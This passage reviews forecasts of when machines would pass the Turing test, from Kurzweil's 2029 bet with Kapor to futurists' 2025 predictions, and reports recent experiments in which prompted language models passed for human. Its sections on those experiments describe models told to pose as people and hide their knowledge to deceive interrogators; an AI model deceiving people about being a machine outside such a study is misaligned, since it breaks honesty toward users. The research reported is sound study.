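Encountering ELIZA in 1969 convinced Epstein that a program would pass the Turing test by 1970. Unless one accepts Shieber's argument about ELIZA, no program passed for more than forty years, even by the loose standard of 2014. Epstein recalled this forecast only in 2006, so its exact wording is lost. By then he found progress "painfully slow" and gave no new date, but he still expected machines to succeed because computers would get smarter and the human witnesses would not.

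The 2008 final produced more cautious forecasts. When a magazine raised the possibility of a pass in 2009, Jensen wrote that he would bet everything against it, and he was right. Shah would not have bet on it either, but she thought a program might reach 30% in "four or five years time" under the 2008 rules. Shah (2009) also told Jensen that she felt sure Eugene, already a three-time runner-up, would win the Loebner Prize one year, but it never did.

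Shah's forecast of 30% came true in June 2014, about five and a half years after the 2008 final. Few forecasts in this field have come true roughly on time, although Shah helped to run the event that fulfilled hers. The forecast also required very little progress, since a program no better than Elbot, which fooled 25% of judges in 2008, would have had about a one in five chance of fooling ten or more judges out of thirty.

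## Ray Kurzweil's date of 2029 and the bet on it

Ray Kurzweil foresaw the outline of the dispute over Eugene Goostman 24 years before it happened. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), he made up a newspaper report in which a university announces that its program has passed the Turing test. Other computer scientists object that the judge knew too little about artificial intelligence and had too little time for questions. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found Eugene lacking, posted a transcript, and expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine really passed. By then he had a $20,000 bet that a machine would pass by the end of 2029.

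### From a fifty-year range to one year

In *Passing the Turing Test*, a chapter of his 1990 book, Kurzweil argued that no single day would settle whether machines had passed. He expected disputed reports of passes to begin in the first decade of the new century and the controversy to last for decades. He thought machines would eventually do well enough that no reasonable person familiar with the field would doubt them, but not until sometime between 2020 and 2070. The book's chronology, which Kurzweil Technologies put online, gives the same range.

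Kurzweil used that range to judge Turing's forecast and concluded that it would be off by a factor of between 1.4 and 2.4 (70 to 120 years instead of 50). This was unfair to Turing, who had predicted only that machines would fool interrogators three times in ten. Kurzweil also wrote that he would be willing to bet that Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and persistent critic of the field, would live long enough for a machine to fool him. Dreyfus was still unpersuaded when he died in 2017.

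| Kurzweil's text | Passes that experts dispute | Passes that experts accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 book | From the first decade of the 2000s | 2020–2070 |
| 1995 talk | 2011 | 2021, with Dreyfus unconvinced |
| 1999 book | Common by 2019 | Routine by 2029, with some controversy left |
| 2002 wager | Not covered | Before the end of 2029 |
| 2005 book | Not covered | By the end of the 2020s |

Kurzweil gave the 1995 talk as though he were speaking in 2030, so its dates are partly storytelling. It mentions 2029, misprinted as 1929, but as the year scientists finish scanning the human brain.

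Kurzweil first gave a date for the test itself in 1999, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which has a chapter each on 2009, 2019 and 2029. The 2019 chapter describes "prevalent reports" of machines passing, but knowledgeable observers reject them because the judges are too unsophisticated or the interviews too short. A fictional judge named Molly needs about twenty minutes to spot the machine, and some of her colleagues have no idea which witness it is. In the 2029 chapter, computers "routinely pass apparently valid forms" of the test, and people still argue whether that makes them equal to humans.

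Later lists have mixed up these chapters. AGIRecord's *Ray Kurzweil*, an entry on a website that collects AI forecasts, quotes him as predicting for 2019 that "Computers routinely pass the Turing Test", and marks him wrong. But in the 2019 chapter he described a consensus that no computer had yet passed a valid test. There is similar confusion about 2020. In the prologue he predicted that computers would match the brain's memory and speed around that year, but he warned that matching its flexibility would also take the right software.

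Kurzweil has kept to 2029 since 1999. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a research group's summary of his 2005 book, gives the same date, along with his better-known forecast of a "singularity", a drastic break in human history, in about 2045. In 2019, according to COSM's *Tech Pioneer Ray Kurzweil We Will Merge with Computers by 2045*, he repeated the 2029 date at a technology conference and said that 30% of AI experts agreed. The publisher's description of the 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, still gives 2029 as his date for human-level intelligence. The date was thirty years away when he first gave it and is now about three years away, and he has not moved it, which is unusual in this field.

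In 1995 Kurzweil thought human bodies would take longer to recreate than minds, because robotics improved only steadily while computing improved exponentially. But about a decade later, in his magazine article *The Future of Robots*, he expected engineers to be able to build "fully humanlike androids" by 2029 as well.

### How Kurzweil calculated the date

Kurzweil began by observing that the computing power a fixed sum would buy had been doubling since the start of the twentieth century. Each doubling took three years at first, two years in the 1950s and 1960s, and one year by the late 1990s. Engineers had sustained this growth by changing technology whenever one approach reached its limits, moving from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected three-dimensional chips to come next.

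He then estimated how much computation a brain performs:

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

Kurzweil then looked for the year when an affordable computer would reach that figure. In his 1999 book, he predicted that a $1,000 computer would perform about 10¹² calculations a second in 2009, that a $4,000 device would match one brain in 2019, and that a $1,000 device would match a thousand brains in 2029. (The book's list of contents gives $1,000 for 2019 as well, but $4,000 fits the other figures better.) These numbers imply that computing power per dollar doubles about every ten months, faster than the yearly doubling he described in the prologue. In 1995 he had explained such a pace by saying that chips were getting both faster and denser, each on an 18-month cycle, and that a machine that runs many calculations side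 by side benefits from both.

Because computing power grows exponentially, the date depends little on the estimate of how much computation the brain needs. If the brain needed ten times as much, computers would match it less than three years later at Kurzweil's pace. The doubling time matters much more. Starting from the same computer in 2009, a doubling every 18 months would move the date from 2019 to about 2027, and a doubling every two years to about 2034.

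Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar calculation in a 1998 article, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* He started with the retina, which researchers understood well enough to imitate, instead of counting neurons. He estimated that it detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second, and that a robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection. That comes to a billion instructions a second. Because the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, he scaled this up to 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain.

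Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain was 200 times lower than Kurzweil's, yet he expected cheap machines to reach it only in the 2020s because he assumed slower growth in computing power. At Kurzweil's growth rate, a $4,000 device would have reached Moravec's estimate by about 2013. The two men's agreement on roughly the same period is therefore weaker support for the date than it looks. Moravec also made no separate allowance for software, since he thought AI programs tended to improve as fast as researchers got better hardware.

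Computers missed Kurzweil's hardware target for 2019. The blog post *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) compared the target with an Apple desktop computer that cost more than $10,000 and performed 11 trillion operations a second, about 1,800 times too slow. By 2022 a graphics card for under $2,000 came close to Moravec's lower target of 10¹⁴ instructions a second, although its operations and his instructions are not strictly comparable.

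Kurzweil had also allowed for a much lower target, which makes his hardware forecast hard to score. In his 2002 argument for the bet, he cited work on the brain's hearing system which suggested that a computer could do a region's job with about a thousand times less computation than its neurons could theoretically perform. That would reduce the requirement to 2 × 10¹³, and the Apple computer would have reached more than half of that.

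### Ten years for the software

Kurzweil allowed roughly another decade for software. He expected scientists to work out how the brain works and copy its methods. By 2002 they had modelled about two dozen of its several hundred regions, and he thought that within 20 to 25 years scanners the size of blood cells could travel through its capillaries. Like Turing, he expected the machine to start with a fairly simple design and learn, so people wouldn't have to program an adult mind. It would learn partly by reading everything people had written.

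Kurzweil based his claim that the brain's design is simple on the genome. The genome contains about 800 million bytes of information, which he estimated would compress to 23 million without the repetitions, less than the size of Microsoft Word. The brain's trillions of connections must therefore come from a much shorter set of instructions, plus chance and experience. This is a reasonable argument that the design is finite and manageable, but it doesn't show how long people will take to discover it, since even a short proof can take mathematicians a long time to find.

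Kurzweil gave no calculation for the ten years like the one he gave for hardware. In his 1999 book, he predicted that scientists would have decoded fewer than half of the brain's regions by 2029. In the later magazine article, he expected models of all of them within about twenty years. He had more than doubled the amount of brain science he expected by 2029 without changing the date, so he probably did not base the date on an estimate of how fast brain science would advance.

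IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* likewise treats reverse engineering the brain as part of the forecast. But developers didn't have to scan or reverse engineer a brain to build the language models that conversed convincingly in short text tests. Those models are neural networks, a technology Kurzweil favoured, and they learnt from huge quantities of text much as he had imagined.

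### The terms of the wager

Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, took the other side in 2002. The two men made the first wager on Long Bets, a public register run by the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. According to WIRED's *Wanna Bet* (2002), the foundation holds the stakes, which count as charitable donations. In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) set the stake at $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

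*A Wager on the Turing Test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out their rules, which are far more demanding than those of any earlier contest. A committee of three runs the test, with one member from each side and a third chosen to represent a middle position. The committee appoints three judges and three human witnesses, called foils, whom the judges must not know. Each judge chats by text for two hours with the computer and two hours with each foil, for a total of 24 hours across the three judges. At the rate of Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games, a two-hour chat would contain about 175 messages. The computer and the foils may all lie about themselves.

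To pass, the computer has to meet two conditions:

- **Human determination:** at least two of the three judges say that it is human.
- **Rank order:** each judge ranks the four witnesses from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must equal or exceed the median rank of at least two foils.

A hypothetical set of verdicts shows how a computer can meet one condition and fail the other. Each cell gives the judge's verdict, then the rank.

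| Witness | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | Human, 2 | Human, 2 | Machine, 1 | 2 |
| Foil A | Human, 4 | Human, 3 | Human, 4 | 4 |
| Foil B | Human, 3 | Human, 4 | Human, 2 | 3 |
| Foil C | Machine, 1 | Machine, 1 | Human, 3 | 1 |

Two judges took the computer for a human, so it meets the human determination condition. But its median rank of 2 beats only Foil C, so it fails on rank order and Kapor is still winning. If Judge 1 had swapped the adjacent ranks of the computer and Foil B, both would have had a median of 2, and the computer would have passed because ties count in its favour.

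Luck plays a large part with so few judges. If the judges can't tell a computer from the human foils at all and rank everyone at random, the computer, or a fourth human in its place, will meet the rank order condition only 9 times in 16, or about 56% of the time.

The rules require at least three such trials in a session but do not specify how to combine the results. This perfect imitator would have a 92% chance of meeting the rank order condition if it had to succeed in only one of three trials, 59% if it needed two, and 18% if it needed all three. The human determination condition would lower each figure further. The committee has the power to decide how the trials are combined, and its choice could affect the outcome as much as the quality of the machine.

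The rules also leave the judges' expertise to the committee's "best judgment". Kapor's argument assumes a skilled and hostile judge, but the terms don't guarantee one.

### Experience and text

Kapor based his case on the nature of conversation rather than the speed of computers. He could imagine a machine winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which IBM's Watson did in 2011, because quizzes reward stored facts. But he argued that people's experience of their bodies, senses and emotions shapes everything they talk about. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can use it but have never put it into words. A machine that learnt from books would never come across it, and would give itself away to "a smart judge bent on exposing it".

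He granted that scanning a library might produce a kind of savant, full of information but easy to distinguish from an ordinary person. The problem would be what it did not and could not know. He also pointed to the field's record, especially the expert systems of the 1980s, which were supposed to match human specialists but worked only on narrow and rigid subjects.

Kurzweil agreed that a body was important, but thought a virtual one would do. He considered responding properly to emotion the most complex thing people do, and therefore central to the test. But the brain did this, he thought, so a machine that copied its methods could too. To pass the test, a machine must react convincingly to feelings, and a judge who sees only text cannot check whether a feeling lies behind the reactions.

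The recent text results count against the broad form of Kapor's argument. Language models had no bodies and learnt almost entirely from recorded material, yet they did well at passing for human in five- and fifteen-minute conversations. Most of Jones and Bergen's interrogators made small talk, which is largely about the ordinary experiences Kapor had in mind. He underestimated how much people had written about such experiences. They have written enough about being tired, hungry or embarrassed for a machine to learn what they tend to say about it.

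Those games did not test the narrower form of his argument, about the smart and hostile judge, so it still stands. A judge with two hours could ask a witness to describe taking off a wet jumper while holding a full cup, and then change one detail at a time. Few people have written down the answers, but people can work them out from physical experience. A language model might be able to do this too, but only a long adversarial test would show whether it could.

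Kurzweil predicted the outcome better than he predicted how it would come about. The models did not need to copy the brain's methods or have a virtual body, so he had conceded more to Kapor than he had to. His claim that "no set of tricks or simpler algorithms" could pass a properly designed test remains open, because he never considered five minutes with an ordinary judge a properly designed test. Benjamin Bergen, whose experiments produced the best-known passes, told UC San Diego that the test was increasingly measuring "humanlikeness" instead of intelligence. If Bergen is right, winning the bet would not establish what Kurzweil wanted it to show.

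The savant problem has also taken a form that neither man described in 2002. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, a blog post about Kurzweil's 2024 book, Wink reports the book's claim that AI now has to play dumb to pass, because it answers too fast, writes too well and knows too much. Hiding knowledge is easier than acquiring it, and a model can be prompted to do so, but it is less clear that it can keep up the act for two hours with each of three judges.

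### Where the bet stands in 2026

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have held or scheduled a session under the bet's rules. Kurzweil still repeats his date, and Kapor does not seem to have commented publicly on the results of the recent short text tests. Neither has conceded. Those tests can't settle the bet because they used different judges, shorter conversations and a different standard for passing.

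Kurzweil or any committee member can call an early session, but whoever does so must find the money for it. The Long Now Foundation need not run more than two early sessions before the final one in 2029. An early pass would win Kurzweil the bet immediately, and a failure would leave him with only the expense and some embarrassment. Kapor has no reason to call a session, since he wins if no computer passes. The two men can also agree to change the rules, or the committee can if either man is unavailable, but only if the rules prove inconsistent, unfair, unworkable or out of keeping with Turing's intentions.

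Forecasters have leaned towards Kurzweil, but by different amounts. *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, a play-money market on Manifold, put his chances at 60% in July 2025. It pays out only on an announcement by the foundation. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, stood at 85% that September. Two similar markets were at 52% and 55% by November, according to *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*.

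Odds of 50% or 60% are close to a perfect imitator's chance of meeting the rank order condition in a single trial, so they need not mean that people doubt the machines. A machine could improve on those odds by seeming more human than the foils, as the best models did in short text games, or by getting more than one session.

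## Futurists' forecasts for 2025

Kurzweil and Kapor wrote detailed rules for a single forecast. Most people who named 2025 did so in a sentence or two, for a reporter, a client or a blog, and didn't appoint anyone to judge the result. Several were professional futurists, who advise companies and governments about the future. In *How accurate are your forecasts*, Hines (2009) explains why futurists like himself seldom check their record. Clients act on a forecast, or fail to, at about the time they receive it, so its eventual accuracy hardly matters for their purposes. As a result, he admits, futurists "often lack credible responses to the accuracy question".

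The best-known forecasts for 2025 predicted a computer with the general ability of a person, or robots that could do a servant's work or be someone's sexual partner. They were not about typed conversation, which machines had become good at by then.

### A conscious computer by 2015, 2020 or 2025

Ian Pearson was the futurologist at BT, the British telecoms company, until 2007. In an interview excerpted in The Kurzweil Library's *Inside the future* (2005), he said in February 2005 that computers as smart as people were "possible any time after 2015". By May he was more ambitious. Energy Daily quoted him as concluding that it was "possible to make a conscious computer with superhuman levels of intelligence before 2020". In the abstract of Pearson's *A Glimpse of the Future* (2005), a July talk for telecoms engineers, "possible" had become "will", and artificial intelligence "will rise to superhuman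 levels before 2020". (The abstract also looks forward to "smart yoghurt", presumably a culture of the circuit-building bacteria he had described in February.)

Pearson's argument, like Kurzweil's, started from hardware. In his May interview with the Observer, a British newspaper, relayed by Energy Daily, he said that Sony's new PlayStation 3 was 35 times as powerful as the console it replaced and had one per cent of the processing power of a human brain. The two consoles went on sale in 2000 and 2006. If consoles had kept improving at that rate, one would have matched his figure for the brain in about 2015, the year he had given in February. That would have left five years before 2020 to develop everything else, including consciousness, which he called "just another sense".

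The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same kind of evidence to support a later date. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he compared computers with estimates of the brain's processing power and argued that superhuman machines would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century, or by about 2033.

By 2009 Pearson had added a second reason, that scientists were reverse engineering the brain faster and faster. A reader replied in Times Higher Education's *Tongue-tied 2* (2009) that Arthur C. Clarke, the science-fiction writer, had predicted in 1962 that artificial intelligence would arrive by the mid-1990s. The reader thought the real obstacle was meaning, because machines had no rich model of the world to connect words to, and argued that governments should fund research on the problem as they had funded the Human Genome Project. This was a better diagnosis than Pearson's,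 since no one learned from faster consoles how to make a computer hold a conversation. But the solution came mostly from companies that trained large neural networks on text, not from a public project on meaning.

Pearson pushed his date back as 2020 approached. In a 2015 interview, Trusted Reviews' *Robots could dominate humanity by 2025, says futurist*, he said there could be a computer "conscious and smarter than a human being within ten years". The interview was part of a promotion for a Terminator film, which may explain the headline, but Pearson also urged developers to postpone such a machine until at least 2040 or 2045, because building one sooner would mean relying on luck. The following year he told Business Insider that computers could gain consciousness by 2025, and that a machine from Google's DeepMind might do so by 2020. Between 2005 and 2015, his main date moved from 2020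 to 2025, while the wait he predicted shortened from fifteen years to ten.

In December 2019 he conceded that the earlier date was wrong. "It hasn't progressed as fast as I thought," he said in *Nanobots, ape chauffeurs and flights to Pluto*, a CNN story published by KVIA. He blamed a big recession and estimated that AI had progressed 35 or 40% more slowly than he expected. At that pace, fifteen years of expected progress would take 23 to 25 years, and the machine he had promised before 2020 would arrive between 2028 and 2030. He did not say how he had measured progress, so nobody can check the figure. The recession is also a poor excuse for the forecasts he made in 2015 and 2016, because it was over by then and he could have allowed for it.

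Pearson's July 2005 forecast is the easiest of these to score. He must have meant general intelligence, and in that sense the forecast was wrong. If playing a game such as chess or Go better than any human were enough, the forecast would have been true before he made it, because chess programs could already beat the world champion in 1997.

The 2015 version is much harder to score. By the end of 2025, language models did better than most people on many written examinations, so whether they were "smarter than a human being" depends on which tasks count. Researchers have no accepted test for consciousness in a computer. Pearson also said only that such a machine *could* exist, so if nobody built one, he can reply that somebody might have. He defended another of his predictions, electronic "active skin" printed on the body, in much the same way, telling CNN that the technology was not difficult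 but that too few engineers and companies had decided to work on it.

### Housemaids, butlers and chauffeurs

In 2009 the World Future Society, an association of futurists, also predicted "human-level AI" by 2025. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall responded in a Foresight Institute blog post, *Human-level AI*, that this depended on the definition. He was "fairly certain" that by 2025 machines could do a wide range of human work, and he listed housemaids, butlers, chauffeurs, police and security guards, and many desk and sales jobs. The post dates from September 2009 or earlier, since a sceptical blogger quoted it under Hall's name that month in *Wherein I Compare AI Development To Global Warming*.

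Hall was less sure that they would learn. If a machine had the mind of a two-year-old in 2009 and grew up at a child's pace, it would be in its late teens by 2025, and most people would count it as human-equivalent. This idea is close to Turing's child machine. But Hall thought robots that did their jobs competently and learnt little would also qualify, since many adults don't learn much either. He thought human equivalence was likely by 2025 if it meant doing everything a janitor is supposed to do, but that people might have to wait "a little bit longer" if it meant creating art and literature, doing science and running a business.

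Hall gave his reasons in a companion Foresight Institute post, *AI: how close are we?*. He argued that researchers already understood many of the necessary skills, but that combining them in one system would take a huge, coordinated project, and artificial intelligence was still "a cottage industry". Nobody would pay for such a project when it would produce only the equivalent of "one more dull human". He expected cheaper hardware and better software to change the economics, quite possibly by 2020.

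The sceptical blogger, a programmer, thought Hall was describing a more advanced Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner. Such a machine would keep cleaning while the building burned down. A human janitor would notice the fire, even though people might not think to include that in the job description. The disagreement is about what a job consists of. If it is a list of tasks, engineers can automate them one by one, but if it includes dealing with whatever happens in the building, the last few per cent of the work may be harder than all the rest. Hall's phrase "everything a janitor is supposed to" fits the broader description better, so his forecast is more ambitious than the blogger assumed.

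Only some of his list came true. Driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities by 2025, but only within areas their operators had chosen, and they could not do a chauffeur's other work, such as carrying bags. Language models were doing a good deal of desk work, usually with a person checking it. No robot could do the full work of a housemaid or butler in an ordinary home. Hall also wrote that artificial intelligence would be "really big over the 20s", perhaps like the internet in the 1990s. That forecast is too vague to deserve much credit, but few people in 2009 expected AI's rise.

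He got the order wrong. By 2025 anyone with a web browser could get a program to write a story or paint a picture, often a mediocre one, but no machine had yet replaced the janitor. The economics changed at about the time he expected. However, companies spent most of the money on training large models, mainly on text and images, and much less on combining separately understood skills into a working servant.

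Hall had also set an earlier date for a robot that cleans houses. Robin Hanson, an economist who had worked in artificial intelligence, writes in *I Was Wrong* that Hall offered him a bet in January 1991 that a robotic system would be able to clean an ordinary house by 1 January 2010. Hall defined the job as what his own cleaning service did, which was to vacuum, dust and scrub the bathroom fixtures. He would pay Hanson $100 if he lost and collect $50 if he won, so the bet made sense for him only if he was at least two-thirds sure of winning. Hanson put the chance between one in five and four in five, and declined.

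That forecast failed, but it was better than the one for 2025 because Hall stated the tasks, the deadline and his odds. Robots could vacuum by 2010, but they did not dust or scrub bathrooms. Over eighteen years, Hall's date for domestic robots slipped by about fifteen years, and the job grew from three chores to all of a housemaid's work. Hanson later regretted not taking the bet. He thought he should have asked older researchers, who had seen how slowly the field moved, instead of chatting with other young people. He guessed that most American households would not leave more than half of their cleaning to robots for at least another two decades.

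Groups of experts made similar forecasts. KVIA quotes a 2006 summary from Elon University saying that futurists and technology experts expected machines to "almost completely take over physical work" by 2020. They were wrong. In Pew Research Center's *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014), a large majority of the experts expected major advances by 2025, and a common theme was that artificial intelligence and robotics would enter nearly every aspect of daily life. That was a reasonable description of smartphone software in 2025, but it was much too early for robots.

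### What Pearson wrote about robot sex

The most famous 2025 forecast attributed to Pearson is one he did not make. In 2015 Bondara, a British sex-toy retailer, commissioned him to write a report on the future of sex for a publicity campaign. In a sentence that LADbible (2025) quotes, he predicted that some people would take up robot sex "as soon as they can afford one, as early as 2025", but that "it won't have much chance of overtaking sex with humans overall until 2050". Fight the New Drug, an anti-pornography group, listed his prediction for 2025 as applying to very wealthy households.

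"It's a small market today, and will be a small market in 2025," he told Guarino in *Futurologist*, an article for the magazine Inverse. He said people could already buy such robots, but they were not very good. He thought the main thing missing was the ability to talk and respond to emotion, and he expected Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, to supply it. As with Hall's janitor, the advances came in a different order. By 2025 talking software was cheap and widely used, but a convincing body was still a hard engineering problem.

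The story changed as newspapers and websites repeated it. IBTimes UK reported the dates accurately, with robot sex beginning among high earners in 2025 and overtaking human sex by 2050. The Sun, a British tabloid, ran its first version on 1 October 2015 under a headline saying "we" would be having sex with robots in ten years. "We" included many people who were not very wealthy, but the article kept the words about affording a robot. On 30 June 2016, according to Know Your Meme's *We'll Be Having Sex With Robots in the Next 10 Years* (2023), The Sun posted the article again under the headline "Women will be having more sex with ROBOTS than men by 2025".

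The new headline replaced "some people" with women in general, and a few early buyers with a majority of all sex. It also put the date for that majority 25 years earlier. Other outlets followed the same day. Complex's *Futurologist* repeated the claim about women and added that robot sex would fully replace human sex by 2050, also an exaggeration. A news-agency story, Business Standard's *Women to swap men for sex robots by 2025*, had the wrong date in its headline and 2050 in its text.

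Business Today Kenya's *Sex robots being made to replace men* contains such an error. Its opening matches the IBTimes UK article almost word for word, but gives 2025 instead of 2050 as the date by which robot sex will become common practice and overtake human sex. The next paragraph still gives 2050.

When 2025 arrived, LADbible said that Pearson had "bet on the wrong horse", in an article that also quoted his sentence about 2050. The article suggested that he had admitted being a few years out, but the remarks it cited, made to CNN about slow progress, concerned conscious computers. Pearson had objected to the headline the day before, in Know Your Meme's *Futurologist Who Predicted We'd Be 'Having Sex With Robots By 2025'* (2024). He said that the report had robot sex "starting in 2025" and perhaps catching up with humans by 2050, and that he still thought this about right. He expected buyers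 to adapt the household robots that two or three companies planned to release, and saw no technical obstacle to a factory for purpose-built ones.

In August 2025, Aluoch (2025) also gave the story a new date, writing in *Robots to become new sex partners much sooner, experts warn* that Pearson had made his forecast about wealthy households late the previous year. According to a picture caption in the same article, women will want relationships with robots more than men will. That is a second possible reading of The Sun's ambiguous headline, but Pearson's sentence about 2025 supports neither reading because it doesn't mention women or men.

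### One report, several scores

A reader could reasonably count the headline as a failed forecast, but Pearson's own sentence about 2025 is more likely to count as a success. Aluoch cites an estimate by Bedbible, which tracks the adult industry, that companies sold 156 sex robots a day in 2024, or about 57,000 in the year. If that is even roughly right, and if the products deserve to be called robots, some people had started using them by 2025. But that success is nearly worthless, because Pearson had said in 2015 that such machines were already on sale and the forecast could hardly have failed. His claim about 2050 is the only bold one in the report, and that date is still 24 years away.

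A count based on press reports could also include the same report half a dozen times, as if several people had independently been wrong. If it used Aluoch's date, it would treat a ten-year forecast as one made a few weeks or months ahead, which matters when testing whether people do worse over long horizons.

Press reports are also a biased sample. People shared The Sun's headline because it was absurd, and the original post had collected some 65,000 quote posts within eight years. Unremarkable forecasts, such as that a small market will stay small, rarely get shared this way. Forecasters' own figures have the opposite bias. Pearson told CNN that about 85% of his predictions come true, and mentioned text messaging and social media among his successes. Without a full list of his predictions, made before the results were known, nobody can tell how many easy ones the 85% includes or how he scores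 one like "possible before 2020".

The only remedy is to go back to what the forecaster wrote or said, as with the claim about Kurzweil and 2019 that AGIRecord marked wrong. Even then, the futurists' record for 2025 is poor. In the table below, which covers general ability and then bodies, every forecast that was both due and clear enough to score outright was a miss. Most of the others weren't scored as misses because they were vague, so a simple count of misses penalises the forecasters who were precise.

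| Forecaster | Made | For | Claim | Can it be scored? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 1998 | About 2033 | Superhuman artificial intelligence | Yes, if "superhuman" means better across the board | Not yet due |
| Pearson | February 2005 | After 2015 | Computers as smart as people are "possible" | No, it has no deadline | None |
| Pearson | July 2005 | Before 2020 | Artificial intelligence "will rise to superhuman levels" | Yes, read as general ability | Missed |
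| World Future Society | By 2009 | 2025 | "Human-level AI" | No, unless someone defines the level | Disputed |
| Pearson | 2015 | 2025 | A computer "could" be conscious and smarter than a person | No, it says "could" and consciousness has no test | None |
| Hall | 1991 | 2010 | A robotic system can vacuum, dust and scrub a bathroom | Yes | Missed |
| Experts cited by Elon University | 2006 | 2020 | Machines take over almost all physical work | Yes | Missed |
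| Hall | 2009 | 2025 | Machines can work as housemaids, butlers, chauffeurs, guards and clerks | Only job by job | Missed for housemaids and butlers, partly met for chauffeurs and clerks |
| Experts canvassed by Pew Research Center | 2014 | 2025 | Artificial intelligence and robotics enter nearly every part of daily life | Loosely | Roughly right for software, wrong for robots |
| Pearson | 2015 | 2025 | Some people who can afford it take up robot sex | Barely, since a few buyers would satisfy it | Probably met |
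| Pearson | 2015 | 2050 | Robot sex overtakes sex between humans | Yes, with a good survey | Not yet due |
| The Sun's headline | 2016 | 2025 | Women have more sex with robots than with men | Yes | Missed, but not Pearson's forecast |

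## Tests of language models in text conversation, 2023–2026

The futurists who named 2025 said little about typed conversation, the only channel where machines caught up with people at about that time. In 2014 the chatbot Eugene Goostman convinced ten of thirty judges that it was human by posing as a foreign child. By 2025 interrogators were picking a language model as the human, over a real person, in nearly three-quarters of their five-minute games. Other researchers have used different models, languages and time limits, and their results range from a draw between machine and human to almost complete failure by the machine.

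### What training adds to a script

Eugene's programmers had to write its replies in advance, and no list can cover every turn a conversation might take. A language model calculates each word from the whole conversation so far, so it can use details a judge mentioned much earlier, such as the colour of his car. It has learnt from text in which people joke, complain, mistype and dodge questions, and it can do the same in reply to a remark nobody has made before.

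By default, though, a chatbot doesn't sound much like a person. After the first stage of training, developers train it further to be helpful, orderly and to disclose that it is a machine, and all of these traits make it less likely to pass as human in an imitation game. Jones and Bergen point out that a model with no instructions would fail simply by disclosing that it is a machine, so the persona prompt has to counteract the later training.

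### Two-party tests in 2023 and 2024

Human or Not, the largest of these tests and one of the first, drew more than 1.5 million players in its first month in 2023, according to *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*. Players guessed right in 68% of all their two-minute chats but in only 60% of those with a language model, so the models passed for human 40% of the time. That is more than the 30% Turing predicted, though players had less than half the time he allowed. The models were still far from parity, because players must have recognised real people more than 68% of the time to score 68% overall.

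The rules favoured the models. Messages were short, each had its own time limit, and players had to take turns. The models had made-up life stories, used slang, made deliberate mistakes and sometimes left mid-game. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) add in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that human players could pretend to be chatbots, which probably made some of them harder to recognise as people.

In Jones and Bergen's first experiment, also in 2023, interrogators judged GPT-4 with its best prompt to be human close to 50% of the time. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, did no better (20%) than the 1960s program ELIZA (22%). Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses before collecting data for their next experiment, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024). After five minutes, interrogators judged GPT-4 human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22%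 and real people 67%. The title overstates the result, because GPT-4 was still 13 points short of parity. When the researchers repeated the test with undergraduates and a newer model, GPT-4o, interrogators judged it human 77% of the time, though in only 63 games.

The prompt for these tests described a young, rather cheeky character who was bad at maths, knew little and didn't mind admitting it. Temtsin and colleagues compare this to Eugene Goostman's persona. The comparison is fair, since a witness who claims to know very little is hard to catch out, but it applies less well to a three-party test, where the interrogator can put the same question to a real person.

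### The three-party experiment

Jones and Bergen released their three-party results as a preprint in 2025 and published them in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays members of the public to take part in research. Each of the 284 played eight games, four as interrogator and four as human witness. The interrogator saw two chat windows side by side and had up to five minutes to decide which witness was human. Messages could not exceed 300 characters, and the programs delayed each reply by a time based on the length of the messages.

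The researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B with two prompts each. The short prompt told the model that it was about to take a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also supplied the human players' instructions, some recent news, and things the other players would know, such as the pay or the psychology courses offered that term. The persona prompt added the shy, slangy young character. The researchers had chosen that character and the two models after trying five prompts and seven models. They ran GPT-4o with the short prompt only.

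The table gives the machines' win rates over the 1,023 games that the researchers analysed.

| Machine witness | Against undergraduates | Against Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% of 107 games | 76% of 147 | 73% |
| Llama with persona | 45% of 108 | 65% of 139 | 56% |
| Llama, short prompt | 26% of 53 | 47% of 70 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, short prompt | 28% of 65 | 42% of 76 | 36% |
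| ELIZA | 18% of 60 | 27% of 73 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 17% of 54 | 25% of 71 | 21% |

With its persona, GPT-4.5 had a win rate above both Turing's 30% and the 50% expected from guessing. The rate was clearly above 50% in both groups, so an experiment too small to detect a difference can't explain the result.

Llama's pass is less secure because it depends on interrogators failing to beat chance. With only 108 games against undergraduates, its true win rate in that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 55%. At 36%, the students would correctly identify the human in nearly two out of three games.

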